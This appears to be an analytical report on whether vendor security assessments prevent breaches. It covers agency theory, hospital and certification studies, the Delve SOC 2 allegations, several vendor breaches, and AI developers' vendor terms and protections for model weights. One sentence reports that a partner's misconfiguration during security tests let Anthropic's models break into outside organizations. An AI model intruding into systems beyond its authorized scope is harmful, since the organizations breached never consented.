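Owners fixed only a modest share of the weaknesses researchers reported to them. Critics of vendor risk programs think most programs do worse, because they collect documents, and a vendor can improve its documents without improving its security. The critics call this checkbox compliance.

### The argument step by step

The critique has five steps, and none of them requires anyone to be a crook.

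1. The vendor knows how good its own security is, and the customer doesn't.
2. The customer relies mainly on the vendor's own answers, which describe a single moment.
3. When attackers compromise the vendor, its customers bear much of the loss, so the vendor spends too little on prevention.
4. Managers judge the customer's vendor risk staff by the files they complete, so the staff have little reason to question a good answer.
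5. Both sides therefore work on the documents, which improve whether or not the controls do.

The first three steps come from agency theory, which economists use to study cases where one party hires another whose work it can't fully observe. Chen and Anwar apply it to vendors and distinguish two problems. Hidden information is what the vendor knows about itself when it signs the contract, such as its past incidents. Hidden action is what it does afterwards, such as cutting its security staff. Audits and contract penalties are the usual remedies, but Chen and Anwar argue that these remedies work only with a steady supply of credible evidence, which a certificate or a yearly questionnaire doesn't provide.

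As an example with invented numbers, suppose a control costs a payroll processor $100,000 a year and lowers its yearly chance of compromise from 5% to 3%. A compromise would cost the processor $1 million and its customers $9 million. The control prevents 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000 of expected losses a year, so it is worth buying for the processor and its customers combined. But only $20,000 of that saving goes to the processor, which would lose $80,000 a year by buying the control. If a questionnaire asks about the control, the processor's cheapest response is to tick "yes" without buying it.

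If customers who pay the processor $500,000 a year would leave after catching it in a false answer, buying the control pays off when the chance of getting caught is above 16%, because 0.16 × $500,000 = $80,000. Alternatively, the contract could make the processor pay half of its customers' losses. The control would then save the processor an expected 0.02 × $5.5 million = $110,000, so it would buy the control even if nobody checked, provided it could really pay $4.5 million after a compromise. The dispute is therefore largely about how often customers check answers and how much a false one costs the vendor.

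The evidence for the fourth step is indirect. Among the companies in ProcessUnity's survey that measure effectiveness, the most common metric is growth in completed assessments. ProcessUnity's *The Cost of the TPRM Maturity Gap* (2026) attributes respondents' confidence to having processes in place, not to proven outcomes. Both points fit the critique, but ProcessUnity did not ask how managers evaluate the staff.

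People who defend vendor programs have an answer to each step.

| Step in the critique | Reply |
|---|---|
| The vendor knows more than the customer | Vetting still removes the worst vendors |
| The vendor answers for itself, at one moment | A written answer is a record, and a false one can have legal consequences |
| The vendor bears little of the loss | Contracts can shift more of it to the vendor, and customers' demands give the vendor's security staff leverage to get money |
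| Managers count completed files | A file shows who accepted a known weakness |
| Documents improve and controls may not | Some documents are hard to get without real changes |

### Hospitals with security for show

Researchers who study organizations call the fifth step symbolic adoption, meaning that an organization adopts a practice to satisfy outsiders but keeps it separate from its daily work. Adoption is substantive if the practice changes what people do. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares symbolic adoption to an alarm sticker on a house that has no alarm. The sticker may still help, since burglars have said in interviews that such stickers deter them.

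Angst and colleagues studied US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with a sample that grew from 3,998 to 5,882. They counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, each hospital used, and matched the counts to publicly reported breaches.

No database records whether a hospital takes its security seriously, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. After 2006, the chance stayed roughly flat in the first group but kept climbing in the second. By 2013, it was 38 percentage points higher in the second group than in the first.

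The researchers labeled the climbing group symbolic because of the kinds of hospitals in it. These hospitals tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, to belong to smaller health systems, and to adopt new technology more slowly. The researchers had predicted these traits from theory, reasoning, for example, that small systems attract less scrutiny and have less money. They had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but those mostly fell into the other group.

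This is weaker evidence for the critique than it seems. The model used breach records to form the groups, so the higher number of breaches in the "symbolic" group is not an independent finding. A small, old hospital may also have more breaches because it is short of money, even if its security efforts are sincere.

The symbolic group must also be small. In 2013, 121 of the 5,882 hospitals, or 2.1%, had a breach. If each symbolic hospital had at least a 38% chance of a breach that year, there were at most about 320 of them, or 5% of all hospitals. On these figures, symbolic adoption cannot explain why breaches are common among hospitals in general.

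The study's 938 breaches include some events more than once, because Angst and colleagues counted a health system's breach for every hospital in the system. The count was 9 in 2005, 202 in 2006 and 37 in 2007. A few breaches at large chains could have strongly influenced which hospitals ended up in which group.

The table shows the study's most surprising result, the change in the odds of a breach associated with each additional security technology. The figures are converted from the published coefficients, and those for 2013 are approximate because the coefficients are rounded.

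| Group of hospitals | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +40% | about +65% |
| Substantive | +46% | about +70% |
| Symbolic | −11% (could be chance) | about +45% |

Hospitals with more security technology had more breaches, and by 2013 this was true in both groups. Angst and colleagues conclude that security investments work better for substantive adopters. But their results show at most that those hospitals' chance of a breach did not rise significantly over time, and they describe the benefit as preventing losses more than improving performance.

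Security technology probably doesn't cause breaches, though Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals attract hackers when they publicize their defenses. They also checked for reverse causation by comparing technology in one year with breaches in later years, and vice versa, and the results hardly changed. Confounding seems a more likely explanation, because large hospitals own more technology and hold more records, and the part of the model that predicts breaches doesn't control for hospital size. Better-equipped hospitals may also notice more of their breaches.

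Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, come closer to testing the critique. They used data from 243 hospitals and allowed for breaches and the hospitals' perceived compliance to affect each other. At hospitals with mature security operations, breaches lowered perceived compliance, but perceived compliance had no effect on actual security. This result fits the critique, at least for organizations that already run their security well.

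### Attesting to something harder

Hospitals can believe they comply without doing much, but a 2009 US law required more of those that wanted payments for using electronic health records. They had to attest to "meaningful use", and the rules specified the type of system and how much of the time they had to use it. In one dataset, only 30% of the hospitals with an initiative to meet the standard had successfully attested to its first stage by 2012. Some of the others were probably late, but the figure suggests that hospitals couldn't attest with a signature alone.

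Researchers matched hospitals that attested to the first stage with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell in the long term. The researchers found no link between attestation and breaches by malicious insiders.

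The results support both sides. The early improvement stalled, as critics would expect if hospitals worked hard to reach the standard and relaxed once they had attested. But paperwork alone would not have reduced breaches by outsiders or, later, accidents by staff. The early rise in accidents may come from staff struggling with unfamiliar systems, or from hospitals noticing more mistakes.

Inspection seems to matter as well as money. According to Angst and colleagues, a 2006 working paper by Levin found that hospitals were more likely to adopt quality management programs in substance when an accreditation body actively inspected them and enforced its standards. These findings all concern hospitals' own operations. A customer that sends a vendor a questionnaire usually doesn't pay the vendor for meeting a standard or send an inspector.

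### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A lax certificate can be misleading. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. Adverse selection occurs when the people or firms most eager for an offer are the ones the other side least wants, as when bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sites.

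Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 popular websites and found that 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the largest seal provider, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Sites with the seal were therefore slightly less likely to be trustworthy, though almost 95% of them were fine.

Edelman blames weak standards and enforcement. Several of TRUSTe's rules repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. The New York attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the contact details of 7.2 million users, in violation of its own privacy policy.

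TRUSTe also earned its money from the sites it certified, so it would have lost customers by setting a stricter standard. Auditors paid by the vendors they examine have a similar conflict of interest.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal survives because some people are slow to learn to ignore it. If all visitors learned to, no site would pay for it. When the first members are reputable companies, worse ones that join later benefit from their good name. A customer reading a vendor's certificate may likewise be relying on a reputation that the certificate earned from earlier holders.

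TRUSTe (2006) replied that on average 12% of applicants fail and that every site has to change its policies, website or practices before it gets the seal. Its figures and Edelman's can both be right. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, then about 17% of applicants were (the 12% rejected plus 5.4% of the 88% certified), compared with 2.5% of other sites. TRUSTe would then have rejected most of the untrustworthy applicants, but the sites it certified would still have been worse than average.

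Edelman's measure of trustworthiness has limits. He relied on SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and looked for junk mail, spyware and scams, and he disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's criteria also differed from TRUSTe's rules, under which a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal.

A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found it had some positive value. This suggests that whether a certificate attracts stronger or weaker firms depends on how hard it is to get. Weak firms gain the most from reassuring their customers, so they will apply if the certificate is cheap and nobody checks. If outside assessors test the controls, as they do for HITRUST's certificate, many weak firms will not apply.

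### The accusations against Delve

Many customers now ask vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period of months, so it should reveal more than an assessment at a single moment. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sold software that helped companies prepare for these audits.

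On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer accused the company Delve of generating fraudulent audit reports, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine *Inc.* The post, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), argues that the company fakes compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that audit conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that controls were marked as effective when evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing.

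DeepDelver also compared leaked reports with each other. According to DevelopmentCorporate (2026), a business blog, 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors. The blog repeats an allegation that Delve made up evidence for employees whom its clients had not enrolled in time.

Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research, Delve says it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It describes the supposedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which sides with the accusers, reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker, not a whistleblower.

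Delve's reply could explain some of the evidence. Companies that use the same software to meet the same standard will describe many of their controls in the same words, so identical text does not prove that nobody tested the controls. But templates would not explain an auditor reaching a conclusion before the observation period ended. That claim is the most damaging, and an outsider could check it by comparing the dates on the drafts with the observation periods.

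The allegations are specific but remain largely unverified. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, complains that companies have turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise, but he says he has not independently verified the claims about Delve. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that on March 28 a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos, but according to WeMoral, no insider has come forward by name. Technology firms distanced themselves from Delve, and the startup investor Y Combinator parted ways with it. They evidently took the accusations seriously, but that doesn't prove the accusations are true.

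Delve's business model illustrates the incentives the critique describes, even if the company did nothing wrong. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by a compliance company, says customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included SOC 2 Type II and other certifications, far less than traditional auditors charge. A vendor that needs a report only to satisfy a customer has good reason to choose the fastest and cheapest route. The customer sees only the finished report and can't easily tell whether anyone tested the controls.

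If the accusations are true, many customers relied on attestations that contained almost no useful information. The vendors may still have been secure, since a young software company with an uninformative report can have careful engineers. Finding out whether such reports lead to breaches would require comparing Delve's clients with similar companies whose auditors did the required work.

### A large customer's complaint

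Some critics run large vendor programs themselves. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He claimed that software as a service, which vendors run and customers use over the internet, is "quietly enabling cyber attackers" (quoted in Alger 2025, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*). He also asked suppliers to show continuously that their controls work instead of relying on annual compliance checks.

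Opet's request addresses the second step of the critique, because continuous evidence would show some of what a vendor does after it signs. His job gives his opinion weight, but the letter doesn't measure how well annual checks work. A bank of that size can also demand evidence that a small customer would never get.

JPMorgan Chase still gives suppliers written requirements for the controls it expects. Its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists the changes in the December edition, which kept the same structure. Written requirements are compatible with continuous evidence, since a supplier has to know which controls to provide evidence for.

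### Which replies have evidence

The best-supported reply is that some documents are hard to get without real changes. Hospitals that attested to meaningful use had fewer external breaches for a while, and the stricter privacy seal did better than the lax one. Most of this evidence concerns attestations backed by money, use requirements or outside checks, so it gives little support to questionnaires that nobody verifies.

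There is also some evidence that vetting removes bad vendors, such as the low rate of insurance claims among certified British organizations. But TRUSTe's experience shows that rejecting the worst applicants is not enough if a certificate attracts bad ones.

The legal reply rests more on theory than on data. Chen and Anwar note that contracts can set enforceable consequences for documented failures, and in the payroll example above, liability alone made the processor buy the control. The closest real test, the 2013 rule on health vendors' liability, left it unclear whether liability prevents breaches. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. Delve says the auditors are responsible for the opinions, and an auditor could in turn blame the evidence a client supplied. A record of a false answer may help a customer recover money after a breach, even if it did not help prevent the breach.

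Vendors can also lose business, as Mixpanel did when OpenAI dropped it after the 2025 incident, but that penalty followed a breach. To deter false answers, customers would have to drop vendors for giving them before a breach occurs. Similarly, a file showing who accepted a known weakness helps only if managers hold that person to account.

The claim that customers' questions give a vendor's security staff leverage is plausible but has no direct evidence. A security manager who can't get money for better logging may get it once a large customer makes logging a condition of the contract. The spam experiment offers a loose parallel, since the worst senders improved when outsiders could see their results. But most users of the British certificate thought they would have put the same controls in place anyway. Researchers could test the claim by tracking security budgets and open weaknesses at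 vendors before and after their first questionnaire from a large customer, and at similar vendors that received none.

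## What individual vendor breaches show

Reports on individual breaches can show which part of a vendor program might have stopped a particular attack, but they can't establish how often such programs work. For each breach, it is useful to ask whether anyone had assessed the vendor, whether a truthful assessment would have revealed the weakness, what let the compromise reach the customer, and what limited the damage. The answers help separate weaknesses that the customer could have found beforehand from access that it could have restricted without finding any weakness.

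### MOVEit and an unknown flaw

The ransomware gang Cl0p carried out the 2023 MOVEit thefts by exploiting a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the thefts affected nearly 100 million people and that extortion attempts went on for months.

The victims of the MOVEit breach included government agencies, financial institutions and health care providers. Regulators expect banks to assess their vendors, so some of the victims had probably assessed MOVEit's maker. Truthful answers from the maker would not have revealed the flaw, because it didn't know about it. An assessor could have asked how the maker tested its code. Vendors with good answers probably have fewer flaws in their code, but they can still have a serious one.

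The flaw exposed customers because they ran the program themselves and outsiders could connect to it. Few could have blocked outside access completely, since the program's purpose is to exchange files with other organizations, but they could control how much it held. A company that deleted each file after the recipient collected it would have lost far less than one that used the program as an archive.

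### Snowflake and the customers' own passwords

In 2024 attackers logged in to the accounts of dozens of customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) traces the logins to passwords that malware had stolen from users' computers. In many cases, perhaps most, a password alone was enough to get in. Okta sells login software, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

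An assessment of how well Snowflake protected its own servers would have missed the problem, which was that a customer's staff could log in without a second proof of identity. Customers could have found this out by asking Snowflake or by checking their own accounts. Some may have thought they were safe because their staff normally used single sign-on, a central login that the customer controls and that can require a second proof. But according to Okta, some Snowflake accounts also accepted a direct login that bypassed it.

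Okta adds that the accounts abused in such attacks often belong to people who have left or to old automated processes that nobody owns. Closing these accounts is part of a good vendor program, but the customer has to do it. A program that only examined vendors would therefore have done little to prevent this theft, but one that also reviewed the customer's settings on each vendor's service could have stopped it.

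### Salesloft Drift, an audited vendor

Salesloft, the maker of the chat application Drift, had the documents that customers usually request. In July 2025, its *Security & Compliance* described yearly audits of Drift's controls by an outside firm for a SOC 2 Type II report. Salesloft also held a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, and auditors renewed the certificate every year. The company described round-the-clock monitoring, yearly tests by security consultants and a program for vetting its own vendors.

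The attackers had already been inside Salesloft's systems for months. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, that dates the intrusion from March 22, 2025. Before stealing the OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud environment at Amazon, the attackers used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, to download code, add a guest user and search for secrets such as passwords.

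Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, almost five months after the intrusion began. On August 28 the Google researchers warned that every service connected to Drift could be affected. Attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

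A more probing assessment might have found some of the weaknesses that Salesloft and Mandiant later fixed. They replaced secrets stored in the code and stopped allowing access through personal access tokens, which work like passwords for GitHub. Salesloft also strengthened the login checks for privileged users and cut their permissions. A customer could have learned of one weakness by asking whether the code contained secrets, if Salesloft had answered truthfully.

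A customer that asked a more general question would have learned less. Salesloft already told customers that it gave staff only the access they needed and required multifactor authentication for its production servers. That may have been true of the servers, but the attackers started with the code. The auditors could also have worked honestly, unlike those Delve's accusers describe, and still not have examined the route the attackers took.

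### Security companies among the victims

Drift's customers included companies that know far more about security than the average buyer, such as Cloudflare, which sells network and security services. According to Cloudflare's timeline (2025), attackers logged in to its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential on August 12 and spent several days studying how the data was organized. On August 17 they copied the text of customer support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

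Salesloft and Salesforce notified Cloudflare on August 23, six days after the theft and three days after revoking the tokens. A stricter notification clause might have brought the notice a few days sooner, but it probably would not have prevented the theft, which was over before Salesloft cut the connections. Faster notice could still have reduced later harm, because Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases. These tokens give programs access to its services. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

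The attackers took only the text of support cases, not attachments, and Cloudflare found no compromise of its other systems. Cloudflare did not report whether it had assessed Drift before connecting it, but it accepted responsibility for choosing the tool.

The number of victims in the Salesloft Drift breach is uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep* gives "over 700" as the number of companies that used Drift, while Okta describes more than 700 organizations as compromised. If nearly all of Drift's customers were compromised, few had effective protection, but if 700 is only the number at risk, many may have escaped.

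Forrester's list of Drift customers includes OneTrust, which suggests that even a company that sells vendor risk software had accepted Drift as a vendor. The list does not identify which customers lost data, so it does not show that OneTrust was a victim.

### Why Okta's stolen token failed

Okta also used Drift, and attackers had a token for its Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attackers' attempts to use it failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Okta noticed the attempts only when it checked its logs after hearing about the compromise.

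Information from other companies supports this account. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of IP addresses. Cloudflare recorded logins to its account from two other addresses, both of which Salesloft lists as malicious. A rule that admitted only Drift's addresses would therefore have blocked those logins. One of the two addresses belonged to Amazon, which also hosts Drift, so a rule that admitted all of Amazon's addresses would have let the attacker in.

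Still, Okta is describing its own logs, and it sells identity software and used the incident to promote a security standard it backs. The protection also might not have worked if the attackers had sent their requests from Drift's cloud environment, which they had entered, because the addresses might have looked legitimate. Okta also suggests binding each token cryptographically to the program that received it, so that a copy fails on another machine.

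The contrast with Cloudflare is unusually informative because both companies used the same vendor and faced the same campaign. The vendor had already been compromised for both, so only reach, in the earlier model's terms, could differ, and Okta can't have escaped by choosing a safer vendor. The reason the login failed is also known directly, so nobody has to infer the effect from a correlation between programs and breaches. This is stronger evidence than most surveys provide, although it concerns one company and one control.

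Since late 2023, Okta's vendor program has required critical software vendors to support technical measures including IP address restrictions, central login, automatic removal of old accounts and detailed logs. Okta credits these requirements with protecting it again in October 2025, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another vendor whose software connects to Salesforce. Drift and Gainsight had both published their IP addresses before the attacks, so other customers could have set similar restrictions.

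Address restrictions take work to set up. Okta had to route its employees' connections through a private network with fixed addresses, and many software services don't support the restrictions. Although Okta is a security company with a written mandate, it acknowledges that some providers still lack measures it considers essential and says it keeps pressing them.

Other customers avoided or limited the damage in different ways. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) covers both the security company and its Secureworks business. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) and a statement by Elastic, a software company, describe two more cases.

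| Customer | Connection to Drift | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Connected to Salesforce | Text of support cases stolen |
| Palo Alto Networks | Connected to Salesforce | Mostly business contacts, sales account data and basic support data exposed |
| Okta | Connected to Salesforce, from approved addresses only | Login attempts failed |
| Sophos | Used Drift without a direct Salesforce connection | Core systems unaffected, but another company's system exposed data on 20 customers |
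| Secureworks | Removed Drift and its connections in April 2025 | Core systems unaffected |
| Elastic | Connected to an email account | Salesforce unaffected, one email account exposed |

Sophos and Elastic could limit the damage without needing to know that Drift was insecure, because Drift could not expose a Salesforce account it was not connected to. Secureworks may have removed Drift for reasons unrelated to security, but the removal had the same effect. It came after attackers had entered Salesloft's code repository and before they used customers' tokens, so a delay of a few months could have left Secureworks exposed.

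Sophos could not fix the whole problem by adjusting its own connections, because some of its customers' support data was in another company's system that the Drift attack had affected. It therefore had to ask its other vendors whether they used Drift, and one had not yet answered when Sophos published the advisory.

### OpenAI and Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, the service that lets developers build on its models. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on November 8, 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*, and learned of the data theft the next day. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating and then shared the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI announced the breach on November 26.

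Besides names and email addresses, the data could include users' approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organization IDs. OpenAI said the breach exposed no chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. On December 19 it clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the API website. It had already notified these users along with the others.

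OpenAI did not report whether it had assessed Mixpanel. Mixpanel publishes a security questionnaire that it filled in itself, listing a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 certificates. Its answer about multifactor authentication is that its product supports it, which tells customers how they can protect their own logins but not how Mixpanel's employees log in. The attackers apparently targeted employees, since Mixpanel reset all of their passwords, so the answer may be truthful but omit what a customer needed to know about this attack.

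Mixpanel also promises to notify customers by email within 72 hours of a suspected breach. It sent OpenAI the dataset 16 days after learning of the export, but had contacted OpenAI earlier, on a date OpenAI didn't give. Mixpanel may therefore have kept its promise, but OpenAI couldn't fully check which users were affected until it had the data.

The Mixpanel breach exposed OpenAI users' details because OpenAI's website sent them to Mixpanel. An analytics company can count visits and follow a user through a site with a random identifier, so OpenAI might have been able to leave out names and email addresses. That would have protected those details even if Mixpanel's security had stayed the same. Mixpanel held no passwords or API keys, so the main risk to users was convincing phishing messages.

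OpenAI began wider vendor reviews after dropping Mixpanel. These might prevent later breaches, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe what the reviews check. If they only collect the kinds of documents that Mixpanel already had, they are unlikely to reveal a similar weakness at another vendor.

### Mercor and its customers' secrets

Mercor recruits experts who produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A hacking group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into a version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor installed that version in late March 2026. Mercor confirmed the breach and told Nolan it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

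Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts on June 25, also traces the incident to malware in LiteLLM, so the cause is well established. The extent of the theft is less clear. Nolan reported that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. But the gang profits by exaggerating, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim.

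AI developers were concerned that the breach had revealed how they train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), relaying Wired, reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that investigations were under way at OpenAI and Anthropic. Benzinga, also relaying Wired, reported that OpenAI had not stopped its Mercor projects. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data, but it was checking whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets.

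On June 25, Mercor (2026) published the results of an investigation with Mandiant and others, saying that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. That could still be many people. The Next Web mentioned a class action covering more than 40,000, which would be less than 1% of the experts. According to teiss, a security news site, Mercor also said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers work on their own platforms. Meta has since ended its work with the company.

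These reports don't establish whether the AI developers had assessed Mercor. A truthful assessment before March could not have revealed malicious code that did not yet exist, and LiteLLM's maintainers removed the code within hours of its discovery. An assessor could have asked how quickly Mercor installed new versions of open-source software. A company that waited a few days would probably have avoided the malicious version, but many questionnaires count fast updating as a strength because it closes known flaws. A sensible vendor would install urgent security fixes quickly and delay routine updates, but a yes-or-no question would not capture that distinction.

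If Mercor's explanation is right, the customers that kept the work on their own platforms reduced their losses by limiting what Mercor held. Mercor faces lawsuits and wants to keep its customers, so it has reason to play down the damage. Nobody outside the investigation can easily check the findings it shared privately with each customer.

### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had decided not to release to the public. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that an unauthorized group had been using the model since its limited release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that member's access and guessed the model's location with help from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor.

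The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group communicated through a private Discord channel and got in on the day Anthropic announced the program. These accounts appear to rely on the same Bloomberg report, so they don't independently confirm each other. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

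If Bloomberg is right, an assessment of the contractor would probably not have revealed the weakness, since the person misused legitimate access. Truthful answers about background checks or staff training would not have identified one dishonest insider. An assessor could have asked which Anthropic systems the contractor's staff could reach, but Anthropic was better placed to know. The group apparently needed only a contractor's account and a guessed address to use a restricted model. Anthropic could have required separate approval for each user of the model, whatever it thought of the contractor.

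The intruders' choices partly limited the reported damage. Fortune says they had not used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its report. There are no reports that they copied the model itself.

The reported link to Mercor also complicates Mercor's assurance that the breach had little effect on customers. A few lines in a stolen message about where a company usually puts its models might contain no customer data in the usual sense, but they could help someone find a restricted model. Measuring a vendor breach by the number of records or terabytes stolen would miss this kind of harm.

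A vendor's mistake can also harm companies that have no relationship with it. In 2026, for example, a partner's misconfiguration during security tests let Anthropic's models break into outside organizations.

### Breaches that leave no report

Salesloft and Mixpanel both had independent audits and were compromised anyway. This is weak evidence that audits don't work, because it would be expected even if they worked well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 such vendors have an audit report and that audits halve the chance of a compromise. The 90 audited vendors then carry as much risk as 45 unaudited ones, so they would account for 45 of every 55 compromises, or 82%. If audits did nothing, they would account for 90%. Two compromised vendors are therefore almost as likely to both have audits if audits halve the risk as if audits do nothing.

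Cases involving one vendor and many customers could provide better evidence. Salesforce could compare the Drift customers that restricted access by network address with those that did not, counting only customers whose tokens the attackers tried. If most unrestricted accounts lost data and almost no restricted ones did, a few dozen companies in each group could show a large effect. The two groups might also differ in other ways, but the login records would show why each attempt failed.

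Even that study would miss much of what vendor programs are meant to do. A company that rejected Drift in 2024 over its questionnaire answers would have no stolen token or failed login to report. Okta could describe its near miss only because the attack on Drift became public and prompted its staff to check the logs.

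## What the evidence means for protecting AI model weights and research

AI developers use vendors for the same jobs as other companies, and also to rent computing power, produce training data and test models. They most need to protect an unusual asset, their model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developers also have research secrets, such as training methods, that a rival could use without copying any weights.

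### What developers require of vendors

OpenAI's published *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) contains the security terms the company writes into contracts with vendors of goods, services and software. Vendors must undergo an independent audit every year, such as a SOC 2 Type II, and those that provide online services must hire outside testers to try to break into their systems. Vendors must also review staff access every quarter and cut off people who leave within one business day. OpenAI may inspect a vendor's records and premises, and vendors must make a reasonable effort to answer its questionnaires.

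A year later OpenAI published stricter terms, *Professional services security measures* (2026), for firms that do professional services for it or on its behalf. A vendor must name everyone who will work on a project at least 15 days before it starts, verify their identities and check their criminal records. Those people may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

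| Term | Vendors in general (2025) | Professional services (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a security incident | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fixing flaws that testers find | 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws, or an explanation | 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high, 90 for moderate |
| The vendor's own subcontractors | The vendor assesses them | OpenAI must approve them in writing |
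| OpenAI's information when the work ends | The vendor deletes or returns it | The vendor keeps confidential data for seven years unless told otherwise |

Most of the newer terms reduce either the vendor's chance of compromise or what it can reach. The seven-year rule increases the risk, since a vendor compromised in the sixth year could still lose the data. OpenAI may want the records for legal reasons, and an individual contract can set a shorter period.

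The 2025 terms seem written with personal data in mind. A vendor that causes an incident by breaking them must reimburse OpenAI, up to the contract's limit on liability, for costs such as notifying the people affected, running a call center and monitoring their credit. Those payments would not make up for the theft of a model. The terms don't mention model weights. If a vendor received weights, they would count as OpenAI's data, and the same minimum rules would apply to them as to its other data, such as a mailing list.

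Anthropic's public documents deal mostly with its own systems. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's four main sections do not require vetting vendors, but they do cover vendors' software and staff. To prevent opportunistic theft of weights, Anthropic recommends central controls on third-party applications and software updates. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends restrictions on both employees and contractors that even the chief executive could not bypass.

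Those recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It expects to meet the recommendation on opportunistic theft but does not guarantee it.

A list on Anthropic's policy update page (Anthropic, 2026), first published in October 2024, addresses in more detail how a compromised vendor might reach the weights. Anthropic planned to scan every incoming software package, let staff computers run only approved programs, and buy those computers directly from vetted manufacturers. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights, and nobody would have lasting access to them without a second person's approval. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

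### How much of this anyone has checked

A published security measure can be a promise, a description of something already in place, or a control that an outsider has tested. Only outside testing is good evidence that a control works, and the developers' documents contain little such evidence.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It treats such goals as public targets, not firm commitments. None of the published goals is about vendors, but Anthropic removes some details to avoid helping attackers, so the unpublished version may include one.

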